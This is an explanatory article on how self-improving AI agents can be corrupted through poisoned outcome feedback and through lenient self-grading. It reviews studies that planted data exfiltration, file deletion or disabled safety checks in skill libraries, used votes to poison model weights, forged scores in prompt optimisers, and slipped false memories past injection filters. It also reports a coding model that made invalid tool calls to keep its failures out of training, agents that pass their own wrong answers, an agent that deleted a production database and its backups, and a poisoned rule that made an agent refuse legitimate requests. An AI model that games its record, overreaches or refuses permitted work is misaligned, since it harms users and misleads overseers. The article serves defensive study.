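# Protecting self-improving AI agents from poisoned outcome feedback

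## How does an agent turn outcomes and feedback into confidence?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, send messages and carry out tasks with many steps. By default, it starts each task without any memory of earlier ones. Self-improving agents store what they did and how it turned out, and on later tasks they rely more on whatever has a good record. *Outcome feedback* is any signal that an action succeeded or failed, whether it comes from a program's output, a user or a grader. A *success record* is the count or score that this feedback adds up to for one memory or procedure.

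The record affects which procedure the agent chooses next time and, in some designs, determines how closely a person monitors it. Someone who supplies false or misleading outcome feedback, an attack called *feedback poisoning*, can therefore change what the agent learns without touching its code or model. An agent that overrates its own work can do similar damage without an attacker.

### One turn of the loop

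*Memento-Skills* (2026) describes an agent whose language model never changes. Everything it learns goes into a library of *skills*, which are written procedures, often with helper scripts, that the agent stores and follows on later tasks. When a task arrives, a router picks the skill most likely to work, and if nothing fits the agent can write a new one. The agent carries out the steps. A judge, itself a language model, marks the result correct or incorrect, and the system updates the skill's score:

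score = successes / (successes + failures)

Every skill starts with a score of 0.5. If the result is correct, the turn ends. If it is wrong, a language model reads the whole trace of the attempt, identifies the skill most responsible and rewrites that skill's files. If the skill's score has already dropped below a threshold over enough trials, the system tries a different approach or a new skill instead of patching the old one. Each change must also pass an automatically generated test, which the judge scores.

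The loop improves the agent. The agent started with five basic skills, and its library grew to 41 after training on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and to 235 after training on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written academic questions. On unseen GAIA questions it scored 66.0%, against 52.3% for a version that could not rewrite its skills. On Humanity's Last Exam it scored 38.7%, against 17.9%. However, GAIA questions have unambiguous answers, which makes them easier for the judge to grade than office work would be.

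The same loop can run across many people at once. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds a shared skill library from ordinary users' sessions. During the day, each user's agent uploads a record of what the user asked, what the agent did and what came back. At night, the system groups these sessions by the skill they used. An agent reads the successes and failures together, then refines the skill, creates a new one or makes no change. The reasoning is that one user rarely generates enough evidence to tell a general improvement from a personal quirk, whereas comparing different results from several users of the same skill shows where it fails.

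A changed skill and the current version then both run on tasks from that day's sessions, and a model compares them on task success and stability. The better version goes to every user the next morning. Ma and colleagues tested this with eight simultaneous users over six days. They argue that the shared library cannot get worse, because only improvements pass. That holds only for what the nightly comparison measures, so a skill that finishes more tasks and crashes less often will pass even if it does damage of another kind.

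### Where the learning is kept

Some systems put the lesson into the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company Cursor trains its coding model on live use. Cursor serves a version of the model to customers, converts their responses into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests for regressions and releases the result, as often as every five hours. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that trains an agent on whatever follows its actions. If a user has to ask again, that counts against the action, and a passing test counts for it. A judge model votes +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority vote becomes the reward.

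A lesson trained into a model's weights is hard to undo. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason for keeping procedures outside the model, where people can read them and restore an earlier version.

A memory bank is the simplest external store. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) analyses a form in which each entry holds a task, the agent's answer and a score. The agent retrieves similar entries and reads them before it answers a new task. *MemRL* (2026) stores much the same three items and retrieves in two phases, first finding entries that resemble the task and then choosing among them by learned value. The model stays frozen in both cases, but the score still works as a reward because it changes what the agent does next. Asadolahi and colleagues point out that this can happen even when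 retrieval ignores the score, because the agent trusts a memory more if it sees a high score beside it.

Skill libraries turn episodes into instructions. In *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a separate model call receives a summary of each attempt and a checker's feedback, then writes a skill, revises one or leaves the library unchanged. The benchmark then freezes the library and sets harder tasks of the same kind. Across ten model configurations, skills often helped on the tasks that had produced them but failed to carry over to the harder ones. Giving the agent the raw record of earlier attempts frequently worked better than giving it the distilled skill. So even an accurate success record is mainly evidence about the conditions that produced it, and twenty good runs on a test server are weak evidence about how the agent will do on a production server.

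The stores also differ in how much they record about their evidence. In *Closing the Feedback Loop*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object to single confidence scores because a fall from 0.85 to 0.55 doesn't show which facts moved the score or under what conditions. Their system logs each episode in which a rule helped or hurt, and keeps the log even after retiring the rule. Defending against feedback poisoning similarly requires *provenance*, a record of who or what produced a piece of feedback and through which steps. If a store keeps only the score, nobody can correct it after an attack, because they can't tell which reports to subtract.

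### Where the feedback comes from

Execution results, such as a passing test, an error code from a command, or a database query that runs, are the most mechanical source of feedback. They are easy to obtain and hard to dispute, but they cover only what someone thought to check.

Users give feedback deliberately when they write "that worked" or correct a mistake, and unintentionally when they rephrase a request because the first answer didn't help. They can notice things that no test covers, but they can also be careless or dishonest.

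Often neither source is available when the agent has to write to memory. The usual substitute is *self-grading*, in which the agent or a closely related model judges whether the agent's work succeeded. Asadolahi and colleagues found that these grades tend to be too high for wrong answers.

Zep Agent Skills, the commercial service that Chalef and colleagues describe, keeps these sources apart. It stores the reported outcome separately from the strength of its verification, which can be none, self-reported by the agent, or independent (checked by a tool, an authorised person or an outside system). The service sets that strength from the identity of whoever submits the check and ignores any strength the caller asserts. Only successes with independent verification can support a new skill, and a failure followed by a successful retry counts as one piece of support. These rules block the crudest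 false reports, but Chalef and colleagues acknowledge that the service can confirm only where a verification came from, not that it is true. An authorised reviewer who clicks "succeeded" without checking the work therefore still produces strong evidence.

### Promotion

*Promotion* means letting a memory or skill guide future behaviour, or run with less supervision, once the evidence for it is good enough. At this step, a false record starts to affect what the agent does.

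In the system that Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Memory to Skills*, propose, a pattern in the agent's memory becomes a callable skill only if it has supporting evidence, an estimated benefit over doing without it, and recent results that still fit its instructions. After that the system tracks reliability as

(successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

and a user's correction or rejection lowers the figure. Reliable skills enter active use, while unreliable ones stay on probation or go to the archive. The added constants matter when evidence is thin. Under the plain ratio in *Memento-Skills*, one success lifts a new skill from 0.5 to 1.0. Under this formula one success gives 0.67, and three in a row give 0.80. Three trials are still very few, which is why Zep requires a *confidence lower bound*, a cautious estimate that stays low until trials accumulate, before it labels a skill "established".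 But that label is not what lets a skill into use. By default Zep admits a skill automatically once it passes the service's checks, even when a single verified attempt supports it, so that the procedure can help on the very next run.

Promotion can also mean handing over authority. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, move each skill separately through stages, from watching only, to drafts that a person reviews in full, to outputs that a person approves, to independent work. To move up through the working stages, a skill must have a correction rate that is low and still falling, and a person must authorise the change. Demotion needs no authorisation. Weber and Taneja caution that a low correction rate may mean that the reviewer has stopped reading rather than that the skill is good. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, also assign trust to each skill,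 and they bar agents from editing the fields that store it. In their design, actions adjust in seconds, skills over days and company policy over weeks or months. A false report that enters the skill updates can therefore affect policy a month later.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific workflows, is among the more cautious designs. Its agent may read files and edit the user's own workflow without asking, but it needs approval for riskier writes and for every workflow submission. A class of actions, such as resubmitting after a repair, would run unattended only after evidence that it works reliably without human correction.

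### A skill that usually works

All these rules depend on success being the right thing to count. In this field, a *risky behaviour* is one that usually completes the task but occasionally causes serious harm that the success signal does not record.

There is good evidence that success signals miss unauthorised actions and broken procedures. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and checked every change the agents made against what the user had authorised. Among the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% also made an unauthorised change. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward a colleague's email, two emails match the description, and the agent sends one without asking which. Excluding ambiguous requests like this one, the share was 4.1%. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined 32 GPT-5 runs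 in an airline setting that had earned full reward even though a judge model had flagged them for breaking procedure. Thirty were real violations, including some offers of compensation that the policy did not allow. Neither study measured how serious the consequences would have been, so the rate of serious unrecorded harm remains unknown. *Memento-Skills* also distinguishes between a skill that works and one that is safe to run in production, and leaves safety testing to future work.

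In an invented example, a skill deletes old backups to free disk space before a software release. A run counts as a success if it frees the space and the release goes out. Honest reports arrive at about two a day. After ten days there are 20, with 12 successes and 8 failures. The score is 12/20 = 0.60, or 0.59 with the constants that Tang and colleagues add. A person approves every deletion for now, but the skill may run unattended once its score reaches 0.80.

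Those reports don't cover whether a deleted backup was the last good copy. Somebody finds that out when they need to restore data, perhaps weeks after the run was recorded as a success.

Losing backups to an agent is a realistic worry. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, along with the backups stored beside it. The company's founder said a single call to its cloud provider deleted both, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Neither account involves a poisoned success record, so the case shows only how much damage one unattended deletion can do.

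### Who could corrupt the record

One user could poison the feedback without much malice. A developer tired of approving deletions might mark every run a success to get the approval step removed. A group could agree to do the same. A single party could also open many accounts and pose as separate people, using what security researchers call *Sybil identities*. An attacker planning to extort the company would have a reason to do this, since a victim without backups is more likely to pay. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats both ordinary users and Sybil accounts as possible attackers on SkillClaw's shared pool, and in most of its trials the planted behaviour ended up in the finished skill.

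An agent can also distort its own feedback, without any false reports or intent to deceive. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor's training process originally discarded any example containing an invalid tool call. The model learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the record and avoided the penalty. This continued until Cursor began counting broken calls as negative examples.

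An agent builds confidence from outcomes and feedback much like a seller builds a rating on an online marketplace. The seller's score comes from strangers' reports, a good score brings more customers and so more ratings, and dishonest sellers buy fake reviews. Marketplaces have worked on fake reviews for years, and some of their methods carry over. But unlike a seller, the agent also produces much of the evidence it is rated on. It chooses which skill to run, carries it out, generates the log that others rely on and sometimes judges the result. In the SkillClaw experiment, one model, Qwen3-Max, performed the tasks, rewrote the skills and validated the rewrites. An agent's record could therefore still be wrong even if all feedback from fake users were removed.

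## How much false feedback does it take to change what an agent learns?

The amount depends mainly on how a system turns feedback into behaviour. If it only counts successes, honest reports dilute false ones. In the backup example, the skill has 12 successes in 20 honest reports and may run unattended once its score reaches 0.80. Twenty false successes would lift it to 32/40, or 0.80. At that threshold and success rate, an attacker needs one false report for each honest one, so 200 honest reports would require 200 false ones.

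Systems that rewrite instructions or retrain a model respond to false feedback less predictably than systems that count outcomes. In experiments, a handful of false records was sometimes enough to change what the system learned, and adding honest records often gave little protection. The attackers in these experiments control different things (a whole session record, a vote, a score, or a piece of text that the agent reads), so their success rates can't be ranked.

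### Skills

Chen and colleagues attacked SkillClaw's shared library from ordinary user accounts. The attacker can read the targeted skill and submit a few session records, but can't see anyone else's records, edit the library or alter the software that updates it.

Each trial gave the system 30 records of spreadsheet work, three of them from the attacker, and ran one update of an existing spreadsheet skill. The attacker tried to add one of four behaviours to the skill: sending out confidential data, deleting source files, installing software from a source the attacker chose, or turning off safety checks before publishing. The attacker's chosen behaviour entered the skill in 546 of 600 trials (91.0%).

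The result varied with the language model that rewrote the skill. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B each wrote the behaviour into the skill in all 100 of their trials, while GPT-5.4 did so in 70. GPT-5.4's results also varied by behaviour. It wrote the disabled safety checks into the skill in 24 of 25 trials, but the changed software source in only 7.

Chen and colleagues ran the same test on Trace2Skill, which analyses each execution log separately and then merges the lessons into a skill. Here the attacker's three records described failed tasks, and the behaviour entered the skill in 369 of 600 trials, or 61.5%. File deletion entered the skill in 124 of 150 trials, but disabling safety checks did so in only 28. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because Trace2Skill looks for whatever a failed run was missing, and turning off a safety check rarely looks like a missing step.

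They also varied the number of records on SkillClaw, using one representative model:

| Attacker's records | Total records | Trials in which the behaviour entered the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5 of 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 21 of 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 10 | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 100 | 22 of 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 of 5 |

The jump from one record to two occurs because a skill library is meant to keep patterns and ignore accidents, so it favours whatever recurs. Suppose each honest record has a 1% chance of containing some odd step by accident. In a batch of 30, the step has a 26% chance of appearing at least once, but only about a 4% chance of appearing twice or more. Waiting for a second appearance therefore removes most accidents, but an attacker needs only one more record to get past it. The calculation also assumes that records are independent, which an attacker's are not, so Chen and colleagues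 also piloted a rule based on support from separate users rather than separate records.

The table also shows that honest records diluted the attack very little, since three false records worked almost as well among 100 as among 30. An honest session about spreadsheets usually doesn't mention deleting files, so it provides no evidence against doing so. With a success count, however, an honest failure report directly lowers the score.

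The behaviour was also more likely to enter the skill when it seemed to explain why the task had succeeded. It entered in all 25 trials in that case, compared with 8 or 11 of 25 when the attacker's records merely contained it, depending on how they presented it.

These experiments measured the skill's text, not harm. A trial counted as a success for the attacker if new wording in the skill described the behaviour. No agent then carried it out, and a real agent might refuse, or its permissions might block the action. The wording was also milder than the four categories suggest, because Chen and colleagues used harmless stand-ins, such as cleaning up a temporary test folder in the deletion trials. A model may accept that more readily than an instruction to delete someone's only copy, so the results may overstate how easily openly destructive steps get into a skill.

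Chen and colleagues also switched off two optional SkillClaw checks, one that judges session quality and one that tests each new skill before release. Neither examines who supplied the evidence, but either might have stopped some attacks. A test based only on task success could easily miss them. An agent with one poisoned skill fully solved 20.0% of 100 ordinary spreadsheet tasks, against 18.0% for an agent with no skill. The poisoned skill clearly still worked, although the gap is only two tasks and doesn't show how the skill compares with a clean one.

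Each trial also ended after a single update. In a live system, agents working for honest users would follow the poisoned skill and produce new records that contain the behaviour. The next update could then treat these users' records as independent support for it. Chen and colleagues raise this possibility but did not measure it.

### A failed reproduction

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *SkillPoison*. They tried the same attack on nine cases in Trace2Skill and nine in AutoSkill, which builds skills from a user's conversations. The attack never fully succeeded on either system, and Trace2Skill rejected all nine of its cases at the analysis stage.

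If the attack really worked 61.5% of the time on Trace2Skill, the chance of nine failures in a row would be about 1 in 5,000, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. However, at the rate Chen and colleagues found for disabled safety checks (28 in 150), the chance would be about 1 in 6. The choice of behaviour could therefore explain much of the gap. The harmless stand-ins may explain more of it, if the behaviours Zhang and colleagues planted looked more openly malicious.

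The two teams also counted success differently. Zhang and colleagues counted it as a failure if only part of the behaviour appeared in the skill. This might explain some of the AutoSkill result, but not the outright rejections by Trace2Skill. They did not test SkillClaw, so their result doesn't contradict the 546 of 600.

The attack did work in their later experiments. They adapted it to plant habits that are reasonable in some situations and wrong in others, such as judging that two sentences mean the same thing because they contain the same words. They also measured what the agent did afterwards. On Trace2Skill with the model DeepSeek V4-Flash, accuracy at recognising paraphrases fell from 78.57% to 5.71%. Of the answers that had been right before the attack, 93.55% became wrong in the intended way. With GPT-5.5 in place of DeepSeek, 3.76% did.

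The attack also needed more records here. On the paraphrase task with DeepSeek, it turned 29.40% of previously correct answers wrong with five records, 62.40% with ten and 93.55% with fifteen. All the records that formed the skill were the attacker's, so this test was much easier for the attacker than one with three records in 30. SkillPoison is mainly about a different attack, built from true successes, and its version of the earlier attack is only an approximation.

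Skill-building systems probably can reject a step that looks harmful but struggle with one that looks like sensible advice, and the choice of model probably matters a great deal. With two checks turned off, three false records in 30 were enough to change what SkillClaw learned. This result shows a serious weakness in one design, but it isn't a general rate for agents that learn skills.

### Model weights

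*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies a single user who can only write prompts and vote answers up or down. The user can't write the model's answers, so the attack depends on rewarding false answers the model produces. This kind of influence is realistic because companies such as Cursor already train on their customers' reactions. Work on poisoned preference data in 2024 mostly assumed a more powerful attacker, who controlled both the question and the answer.

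Hillel and colleagues first measured an upper bound by placing false answers directly in the training data, which an ordinary user could not do. These made up 200 of the 2,000 examples. The trained model then chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice trials and gave it in 93% of answers to open questions.

When the attack used only prompts and votes, again with 10% of examples poisoned, the effect was smaller but still large on multiple-choice questions. The model chose a false statement about an invented animal 51% of the time, up from 5%, and 65% of the time in a stronger version of the attack. Its general ability barely changed, so a routine capability test would not have revealed the problem.

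Poisoning was less effective on open questions. When asked about the invented animal without a list of options, the model usually went back to its original answer. Even when Hillel and colleagues raised the number of poisoned examples to 5,000 in 10,000, only 16% of its answers were false. Insecure code was the exception, since 60% of the model's open-ended solutions turned off a security check on web connections even with the original number of poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to make it believe a new fact. An agent's risky shortcuts are probably more like the insecure code, since a capable agent already knows how to delete files or skip a test.

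The effect also depended on the training method. The main results used KTO, which learns from separate up and down votes. Under DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the effect was only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. On these figures DPO was much more resistant, although Hillel and colleagues call the two methods comparable.

Honest votes again gave limited protection. In a test with false financial news, the untouched model chose the false headline 34% of the time. After training on 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, it did so 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues think this happened because the false votes all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary votes concern other subjects and so don't counteract them. The same thing happened with skills, where honest sessions rarely contained evidence against the planted behaviour.

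These experiments used two models with about 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind leading commercial agents. They tested facts and short pieces of code, not long sequences of actions. Commercial services may also filter votes in ways that outsiders can't examine. Still, the experiments show that an attacker can change a model's weights without access to the training data, sometimes with a few hundred votes.

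### Prompts

An agent can also store what it learns in its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every task. A prompt optimiser automates this by showing a language model a batch of tasks, answers and scores and asking it to write better instructions.

In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compared an attacker who supplies harmful requests with one who corrupts the scores. They ran the optimiser for 50 steps, measured how often the resulting model complied with harmful requests it had not seen, and used the worst step as the result.

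Harmful requests alone did not make the model more compliant. It complied with 7% of them at the start and never more than 5% afterwards, because the optimiser responded to the first batch by adding safety instructions. But when Zhao and colleagues replaced the helpfulness score with one that rewarded harmful answers, compliance rose from 7% to 54%, even though the optimiser's stated goal was still helpfulness. With GPT-5.1 in place of GPT-4.1, compliance rose from 1% to 24%.

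That attacker controls every score, so the result shows how much feedback matters, not how little false feedback is needed. A weaker attacker, who could only insert forged scores into the text of the requests, raised compliance from 7% to 30%. Zhao and colleagues found that compliance still rose from 8% to 18% when only a tenth of the requests came from the attacker's harmful set and most of the rest were harmless. In the version where every request was harmful, clearly marking where each request began and ended, so that the optimiser could tell forged scores from real ones, limited peak compliance to 15%.

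Compliance with harmful requests rose to 27% even without an attacker, when the requests came with a genuine score for correctness instead of helpfulness. Unlike the correctness score, the helpfulness score apparently gave some credit for safe answers. Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment only once and reported the peak, so small differences between these figures mean little, but the gap between poisoned requests and poisoned scores is too large to dismiss for that reason.

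### Memories, and why injection filters miss them

Developers already use filters against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, found that these filters only partly protect the agent's memory.

The attacker has no access to the agent and can only plant text in outside content that the agent will read. One of the six attacks is close to feedback poisoning because the planted text is a false record of a successful past task. The agent OpenClaw saved such records to memory in 31.67% of cases, and another agent, Hermes, in 73.33%. Once saved, the false record influenced a later session in 11.72% of cases for OpenClaw and 35.45% for Hermes. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of roughly 4% for OpenClaw and 26% for Hermes.

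Much of the difference comes from how freely each agent uses its memory. Hermes saves more and loads its saved memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw checks its memory only when it decides to search. Dash and colleagues used the same language model for both agents, so the model doesn't explain the difference.

They then tested four injection filters. The best, PromptArmor, caught 67.67% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.00% of harmless content. It caught 84.44% of attacks that contained an explicit instruction or trigger, but only 42.50% of those that read like ordinary facts, experiences or procedures. The other three caught between 23.00% and 52.33% overall, and two of them also flagged around half of the harmless content. Retraining or adapting the filters to memory poisoning helped two of them modestly and made PromptArmor slightly worse.

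Filters can learn to spot the commands that prompt injection usually contains, but they can miss false feedback such as "This approach worked last time", which contains no command and looks exactly like a useful memory. A filter can't tell from the text alone whether the claim is true, because that depends on what happened last time.

Honest history seems to protect memories better than it protects skills or weights. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems by planting one malicious instruction in content that an agent read, then tracking its effect on later tasks. The instruction was injected content rather than outcome feedback, but the way it spreads through memory is relevant to both. All five systems retrieved the instruction less often when the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations. In one system, Letta, the share of later tasks in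 which the agent carried out the attacker's aim fell from around 15% to zero. In the worst case, Memora, the share was 5.32%, though 45.16% of runs still contained at least one such task.

Each time an agent searches its memory, it retrieves only some entries, so it is less likely to retrieve a false one when more entries come from honest feedback. But the agent reads a false sentence in a skill every time it uses that skill.

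### Feedback that makes an agent too cautious

An attacker may also want to stop an agent from doing something useful. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) shows how this can happen in SED, a defence that learns from attacks. After each task, a judge model decides whether the agent did anything harmful. If it did, another model call writes a security rule that the agent consults from then on.

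The attacker in this study controls one piece of text that the agent reads. In a simulated Slack workspace, the attacker used this text to trick the agent into adding an outsider to a private channel. SED correctly classified this as harmful, but the rule it wrote often treated adding people to channels as suspicious in general. Across ten repetitions, the agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people before the attack, and 18 afterwards. It refused at least one legitimate request in every repetition, while its performance on unrelated tasks did not change.

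One episode of false feedback was enough to change what the agent learned, and further attacks did not broaden the rule. SED still blocked the original trick in all 60 attempts, so the defence would have looked perfect in a test that measured only security. Ordinary use afterwards brought the completion rate back to about 60–65%, but the rule stayed in memory.

The attack works only if the agent falls for the trick. Three other models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, resisted it, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. Noor and Jiang also planted false logs and receipts as evidence that something harmful had happened, but the judge rejected all ten because it relied on the agent's actions rather than the claims in the text.

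Two methods of keeping the rules narrow helped the poisoned agent complete more legitimate requests. In a second batch of runs, it completed 52% of them without either method. Showing SED a similar but harmless example while it wrote the rule raised this to 82%. Testing each new rule against automatically generated legitimate requests, and rewriting it if it blocked them, raised it to 88%. With a different model, gpt-oss-120b, the harmless example helped more, raising the rate from 44% to 72%, while the automatic test raised it to 60%. Some refusals remained even when the rule was correctly worded, because the agent applied it too cautiously.

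The drop from 50 completed requests to 18 came from a true judgement of harm that SED generalised badly. Noor and Jiang also found that, with no attacker present, SED's judge sometimes marked legitimate work as harmful, such as adding a colleague to a channel or summarising a restricted channel for someone entitled to read it. Those mistakes could produce restrictive rules in the same way. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens.

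## How does an agent inflate its own record when nobody attacks it?

SED's judge sometimes marked legitimate work as harmful with no attacker present. Graders also make the opposite mistake and pass bad work, which is worse for a success record because the agent then builds on the result. Asadolahi and colleagues studied this in agents that grade themselves. The agent passes its own wrong answer and stores it in memory with a high score. On a later task, it retrieves that answer as a successful example, makes a related mistake and passes that too. They call this the *Echo Gap*, in which wrong memories are overrated and the most overrated ones have the most influence on later work.

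Many published memory systems avoid the problem by taking their scores from unit tests, benchmark labels or the task environment, according to *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026). One exception is ReasoningBank, which has a language model grade each attempt. Self-grading is probably more common outside research, where answer keys are rarer.

### How often agents pass their own wrong answers

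Asadolahi and colleagues had three models answer factual questions and grade their own answers without seeing the correct ones. They then used the correct answers to measure each model's *leniency*, the probability that a grader marks a wrong result as correct.

| Model | Leniency | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.31 | 0.26 to 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.54 | 0.49 to 0.58 |
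| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.36 to 0.47 |

These figures show that the problem affects more than one company's models and isn't limited to small ones. GPT-5.4, for example, passed about two in five of its own wrong answers. The figures can't be used to rank the models, because the method for deciding which answers were truly correct differed between them.

Leniency is enough to spoil a simple success count. Let *e* be the agent's error rate, *ℓ* its leniency and *s* its sensitivity, the probability that the grader marks a right result as correct. The recorded success rate is then

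(1 − e)s + eℓ

The backup skill from the earlier example succeeds 60% of the time, so *e* is 0.40. If the agent graded its own runs with a sensitivity of 0.90 and GPT-5.4's leniency of 0.41, it would record a success rate of 0.70. With a leniency of 0.76, which Asadolahi and colleagues measured on an agent that writes database queries, it would record 0.84. That is above the 0.80 the skill needs to run unattended, although nobody has filed a false report. Collecting more runs wouldn't help, because the recorded rate would only get closer to 0.84.

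### How one wrong answer leads to others

An inflated score can increase a memory's influence by making the agent retrieve it more often and rely on it more afterwards.

The retrieval channel operates when the agent prefers memories with high scores. Asadolahi and colleagues model the chance of retrieving a memory with score *Q* as proportional to e^(Q/T), where a lower *T* means a stronger preference for high scores. In a store of 80 correct memories and 20 wrong ones, with *T* at 0.5, the wrong ones account for about 3% of retrievals if every correct memory scores 1 and every wrong one scores 0. If the grader gives all 100 a score of 1, the wrong ones account for 20%.

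The trust channel is the effect of seeing a high score beside a memory. This effect remains even if retrieval ignores scores. When both channels operate, their effects multiply.

### The feedback model

Asadolahi and colleagues combine these steps in a small model of how the store changes over time. Let *p* be the share of trusted memories that are wrong, where a trusted memory is one that the grader marked as correct. The agent's error rate on new tasks is

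e(p) = e₀ + κp

Here *e₀* is the error rate when none of the trusted memories are wrong, and *κ* (kappa) measures how much wrong memories increase it. If *κ* is 0.38, an agent's error rate would be 38 percentage points higher if its trusted memories were all wrong than if they were all right. The model caps the error rate at 1.

The next step is to work out which results join the trusted memories. Suppose that *e₀* is 0.40, *ℓ* is 0.41 and *s* is 0.90, and the agent starts with no wrong memories. Out of 100 tasks it gets 40 wrong and 60 right. The grader passes 0.41 × 40 = 16.4 of the wrong results and 0.90 × 60 = 54 of the right ones. The wrong share of the newly trusted memories is therefore 16.4 / 70.4, or 0.23. In symbols, the wrong share of the inflow is

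eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s)

Without feedback (*κ* = 0) the wrong share would stay at 0.23. With *κ* at 0.38, those memories raise the error rate in the next round, which raises the wrong share again:

| Round | Wrong share of trusted memories at the start | Error rate | Wrong share of new trusted memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Settled | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

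The process settles when the inflow has the same wrong share as the store. Setting *p* equal to the inflow formula and clearing the fraction gives

κ(ℓ − s)p² + (e₀(ℓ − s) + s − κℓ)p − e₀ℓ = 0

With these numbers, the only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.34. Feedback has raised the share that is wrong by nearly half, from 0.23 to 0.34.

The agent's own record would understate the damage. In this example, the true success rate falls from 60% to 47%, while the self-graded rate falls only from 70% to 64%. The agent now fails more often than it succeeds, but someone watching the self-graded rate would see only a modest decline.

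The equations also have a tipping point. If *κ* is large enough, the share of trusted memories that are wrong rises until all of them are wrong, instead of settling at an intermediate level.

### Does a real agent behave this way?

Asadolahi and colleagues tested the model on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that an agent must turn into database queries. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past attempts and saw the grade it had given each one. Retrieval ignored the grades, so only the trust channel could operate.

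The measured values were *κ* = 0.38, *ℓ* = 0.76, *s* = 0.90 and *e₀* = 0.32. With these values, the model predicts that 45% of trusted memories will be wrong, while the calculation without feedback gives only 28%. The observed share was 42%.

This is weaker evidence for feedback than it appears. The agent got about 46% of the questions wrong, and at that error rate the measured leniency and sensitivity imply a wrong share of 0.42, whatever caused the errors. The feedback model's real prediction is an error rate of 49%.

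The figure of 0.28 also assumes that the agent would get only 32% of questions wrong if its memories were clean. The same agent with no memory got 47.6% wrong. Clean memories may help that much, since a correct query on the same database is a useful example. But the 32% comes from questions that retrieved clean memories, and those questions may have been easier. An agent that got several similar questions right will probably get the next one right whatever memories it retrieves. The link between wrong memories and errors held within each of the benchmark's three difficulty levels, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

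Asadolahi and colleagues got better evidence from an intervention. They lowered the scores of memories that failed simple checks, such as whether the query ran and returned anything, and left the rest of the agent unchanged. Accuracy rose from 54.0% to 56.9%, averaged over two orderings of the questions, so misplaced trust in those memories was causing some of the errors. The agent without memory scored 52.4%, so on this benchmark inflation reduced the benefit of memory, but even uncorrected memory was slightly better than none. In a separate test on factual memories, having other language models regrade the answers helped much less than checking them against outside sources.

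The model assumes that leniency and sensitivity are constant, that errors rise in a straight line with the share of wrong memories, and that the whole store drifts towards the make-up of its newest entries. It also describes an average agent, which may not resemble any particular one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, ran agents that answered questions from a store and wrote their answers back into it. In 220 runs whose stores began 90% false, most ended either almost entirely false or mostly true, and the average outcome described only 8.2% of the runs. They planted the first falsehoods deliberately and never deleted anything, so their results don't show how often ordinary agents end up at either extreme. Still, an operator with one agent should not expect it to settle at a figure like 0.34.

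### Invented explanations for failure

An agent can also store false lessons from attempts it correctly recognises as failures. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined Reflexion, a design in which an agent that fails writes down what went wrong and reads the note before its next attempt. If the only feedback is "fail", the agent has to guess the cause.

They analysed old logs of GPT-3.5-turbo in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The agent got stuck on 16 of the 50 tasks that needed at least one note, meaning that at least half of the later notes nearly copied earlier ones. None of the 121 notes on those 16 tasks named the object the agent was supposed to handle. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave. The simulation had restated the correct task before every attempt.

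The agents got stuck less often when the feedback was more specific. With pass/fail feedback, the stuck share was 32% in ALFWorld, 46% on a set of multi-step questions and 82% on a shopping site. It was 17% (4 of 23) on programming problems, where unit tests showed which case had failed. The tasks also differed, and for the multi-step questions "stuck" meant never answered correctly, so the feedback can't explain the whole gap.

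Dixit and colleagues came closer to isolating the cause with a test within ALFWorld. They used a program to extract the failed actions from each log and gave them to the agent before it wrote its note. The share of notes naming the right object rose from 0% to 86%, and the repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. However, the new prompt also restated the task and told the agent to name exact objects, which would by itself raise the share of notes naming the right object.

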